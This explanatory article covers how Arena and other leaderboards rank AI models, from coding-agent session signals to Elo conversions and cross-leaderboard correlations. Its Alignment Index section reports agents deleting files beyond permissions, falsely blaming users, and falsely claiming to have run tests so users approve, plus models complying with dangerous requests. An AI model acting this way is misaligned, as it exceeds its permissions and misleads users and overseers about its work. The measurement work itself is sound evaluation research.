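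Arena (2026) assigns each session to one randomly chosen model and measures the outcome. Random assignment matters because users might otherwise give their hardest tasks to the models they trust most. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real coding sessions without random assignment, warns that for this reason its results for different models are not reliably comparable.

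For each signal, the basic calculation is:

Effect of model m = average outcome with m − average outcome across all models

If users confirm success on 78% of one model's tasks and 70% of the average model's, the first model's effect is +8 percentage points. Arena counts every model equally in the 70% average and gives recent sessions more weight. It then averages each model's effects across the signals.

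A new model that is better than average lowers every other model's score. It doesn't change the gap between two existing models, because the calculation subtracts the same average from both.

The first version used five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval.
- **Praise vs. complaint:** whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages.
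- **Steerability:** whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it.
- **Bash recovery:** how many more commands the agent needed after causing an error on the command line (bash).
- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that did not exist.

Arena's launch announcement also reports that users downloaded more than 50,000 files in one week, but downloads did not count toward the score. They would be hard to interpret, since someone may download a file because it is finished or because they have given up and want to fix it themselves.

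These signals reflect whether the work succeeded more closely than votes do. They still depend on the user, who may approve a program without testing it or praise an agent for its friendly tone. Both models in a battle get the same prompt, but in sessions one model may get harder tasks by chance. To distinguish a 70% success rate from 72%, Arena would need about 4,000 sessions with a clear result for each model.

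Arena still collects some pairwise votes. Since October, users in agent sessions sometimes choose between two images, and those votes count toward the image leaderboards.

### Two signals redefined

The first definitions of steerability and bash recovery both measured how well a model recovered from mistakes but gave it no credit for avoiding them. Arena changed both definitions in the autumn of 2026.

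| Signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability (30 September) | Whether the model fixed a mistake right after a correction | Every reply that Arena can judge, with repeated corrections counting more heavily |
| Bash recovery, now bash reliability (12 October) | Turns needed to recover from an error | Errors the model caused per command |

Suppose model A makes 50 errors in 1,000 commands and fixes each on its next try. Model B makes two errors and needs three tries to fix each. A recovers faster, so it would have scored higher on the old bash signal. On the new signal, A fails on 5% of its commands and B on less than 1%.

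Arena also changed how it finds errors. Its old rules sometimes treated an empty search result as a failure and missed errors hidden inside longer commands. An LLM judge now decides whether the agent caused an error, which should be more accurate but brings back some of the uncertainty of LLM judgments. Many models' scores moved after the switch, even though the models were the same.

By 18 November, Arena (2026) listed four signals: task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Which model ranks first can depend on the choice of signals. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers 1,064,228 sessions, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of the second model. On task completion alone, however, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,346 and Fable 5.2 scored 1,338. If the index is a plain average of the four scores, Fable's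 other three scores must average about 1,537, and its large lead comes almost entirely from them.

### The Alignment Index

A user may be satisfied because an agent has hidden a problem. On 8 October 2026, Arena launched the Alignment Index, which looks for three kinds of failure in agent sessions:

- **Unauthorized action:** the agent does something beyond the user's request or permissions, such as deleting files.
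- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent says a task is complete when it isn't.

The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations generally did better than older ones.

Arena needs this index as well as the main one because of deceptive completion. If an agent falsely claims to have run tests, a user who believes the claim may click "approve", which raises the agent's task completion score.

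Serious failures are rare, so measuring them takes a lot of data. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, where the agent exaggerates its success, in 1.8% of sessions. The Alignment Index had about 3,300 sessions per model on average. With that many sessions, two models with failure rates near 2% would have to differ by about 0.7 percentage points before the data could separate them. The index is therefore better at identifying models that fail unusually often than at ranking the best ones.

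### How far the rankings agree

Reported correlations between Arena and other leaderboards vary widely. For Arena-Hard, Singh and colleagues cited 98.6%, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues found an average Kendall correlation of only 0.48.

The two studies used different correlation measures, but that explains little of the gap. If ratings follow a bell curve, a Pearson correlation of 0.986 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.89. The studies also used different versions of Arena-Hard. How much the models differed in strength may matter more.

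Suppose Arena-Hard's rating for a model typically misses its Arena rating by 40 points. If the models' Arena ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.98. If the standard deviation is only 40, the same errors reduce the correlation to 0.71, and Kendall's tau is about 0.5. A high correlation across models of very different strength is therefore weak evidence that a leaderboard can rank the best few correctly.

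The same caution applies to Moniri and colleagues' debate-based ranking, which disagreed with Chatbot Arena's in June 2024 on three of 36 pairs (8.3%). Their nine models ranged from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4, so most pairs were easy to order.

Pairwise rankings can also agree closely with scored benchmarks, as they did on four of the five in Remeli and Hardt's study. But the LLM judge in that study was choosing the answer more likely to be correct. Voters who choose the answer they prefer may produce a different ranking.

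In mid-October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard, 18 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. But in the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis published on 27 October, Opus led with 58 points and Argon scored 50, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The models' settings could be part of the explanation. Arena's text leaderboard listed Opus 5.5 at its "high" reasoning setting, while Artificial Analysis tested it at "max". In Arena's Coding Index, Opus scored higher at "max" (1,380) than at "high" (1,315). But Argon was outside the top 15 there, with at most 1,229 points, so Opus was well ahead even at "high".

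The kind of task is probably more important. Half of the Intelligence Index measures coding and science, and another quarter measures knowledge work. Many of these tasks require a long series of correct steps, and good writing won't make up for a program that fails. On the text leaderboard, people judge ordinary chat answers, and Argon's 18-point lead means it would win only about 53% of battles against Opus. The two results are compatible if Argon writes slightly more appealing answers and Opus is better at long technical work.

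### When a win rate is enough

When there are only two models, a plain win rate is usually clearer than an Elo difference, and converting it to Elo adds no information. A company deciding whether to replace its current chatbot can run both on the same prompts and report that the new one won 60% of the battles, which is equivalent to a 70-point Elo lead.

When every model faces one baseline on the same prompts, as in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, converting the win rates into Elo points would not change the order of the models.

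Elo-style scores are useful when models face different opponents, because they account for opponent strength. Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against opponents rated 1500, and model B wins 75% against opponents rated 1300. B has the higher win rate, but A's rating is about 1570 and B's is about 1491. A leaderboard like Arena needs this adjustment because models are added and removed.

Win rates also compress differences near 0% and 100%. An increase from 50% to 53% corresponds to 21 Elo points, and an increase from 95% to 98% corresponds to 165. Someone comparing two very strong models by their win rates against a weak baseline could easily miss how far apart they are. But the estimate of this gap is less certain, because it depends on the few battles that the models lost.

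For safety, people often need a rate that does not depend on other models, because a pairwise score can show that one model is safer than another but not whether it is safe enough to use. On 3 December 2026, Arena published a ranking of 15 open-weight models by how often they carried out dangerous requests. According to 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news site, Arena took 735 such requests from real conversations and ran each one five times per model in a sandbox without internet access. Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% of runs and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

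### Scores from different leaderboards

In April 2026, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI benchmarks, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 2003 on its own Elo scale and listed the model's GDPval-AA score as about 1753. The two scores are on different scales, so the 250-point gap between them can't be read as a win rate. Between two models on the same scale, a gap that size would mean that the higher-rated model is expected to win 81% of battles.

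Each leaderboard sets its own zero point, and the gaps between its ratings depend on its prompts, its judge and how it treats ties, so subtracting a constant would not be enough to make two leaderboards comparable.

LLM Stats publishes each model's estimated skill minus three times the uncertainty of that estimate. Two models with the same estimated skill of 1500 would score 1470 and 1380 if their uncertainties were 10 and 40 points. On Arena, both would score 1500, and the less certain one would have a wider confidence interval. The LLM Stats method prevents a new model from ranking high after a few lucky wins, but win rates can't be predicted from the gap between two scores.

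Arena's own agent scores are even less comparable with its text scores. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* gave agent results as percentages, with Claude Opus 5.5 at +20.35%. The November Coding Index uses numbers such as 1,487 that look like Elo ratings but come from session signals. The index has no battles, so Fable 5.2's 107-point lead over the second-ranked model does not mean that it wins 65% of battles against that model, as it would on an Elo scale.
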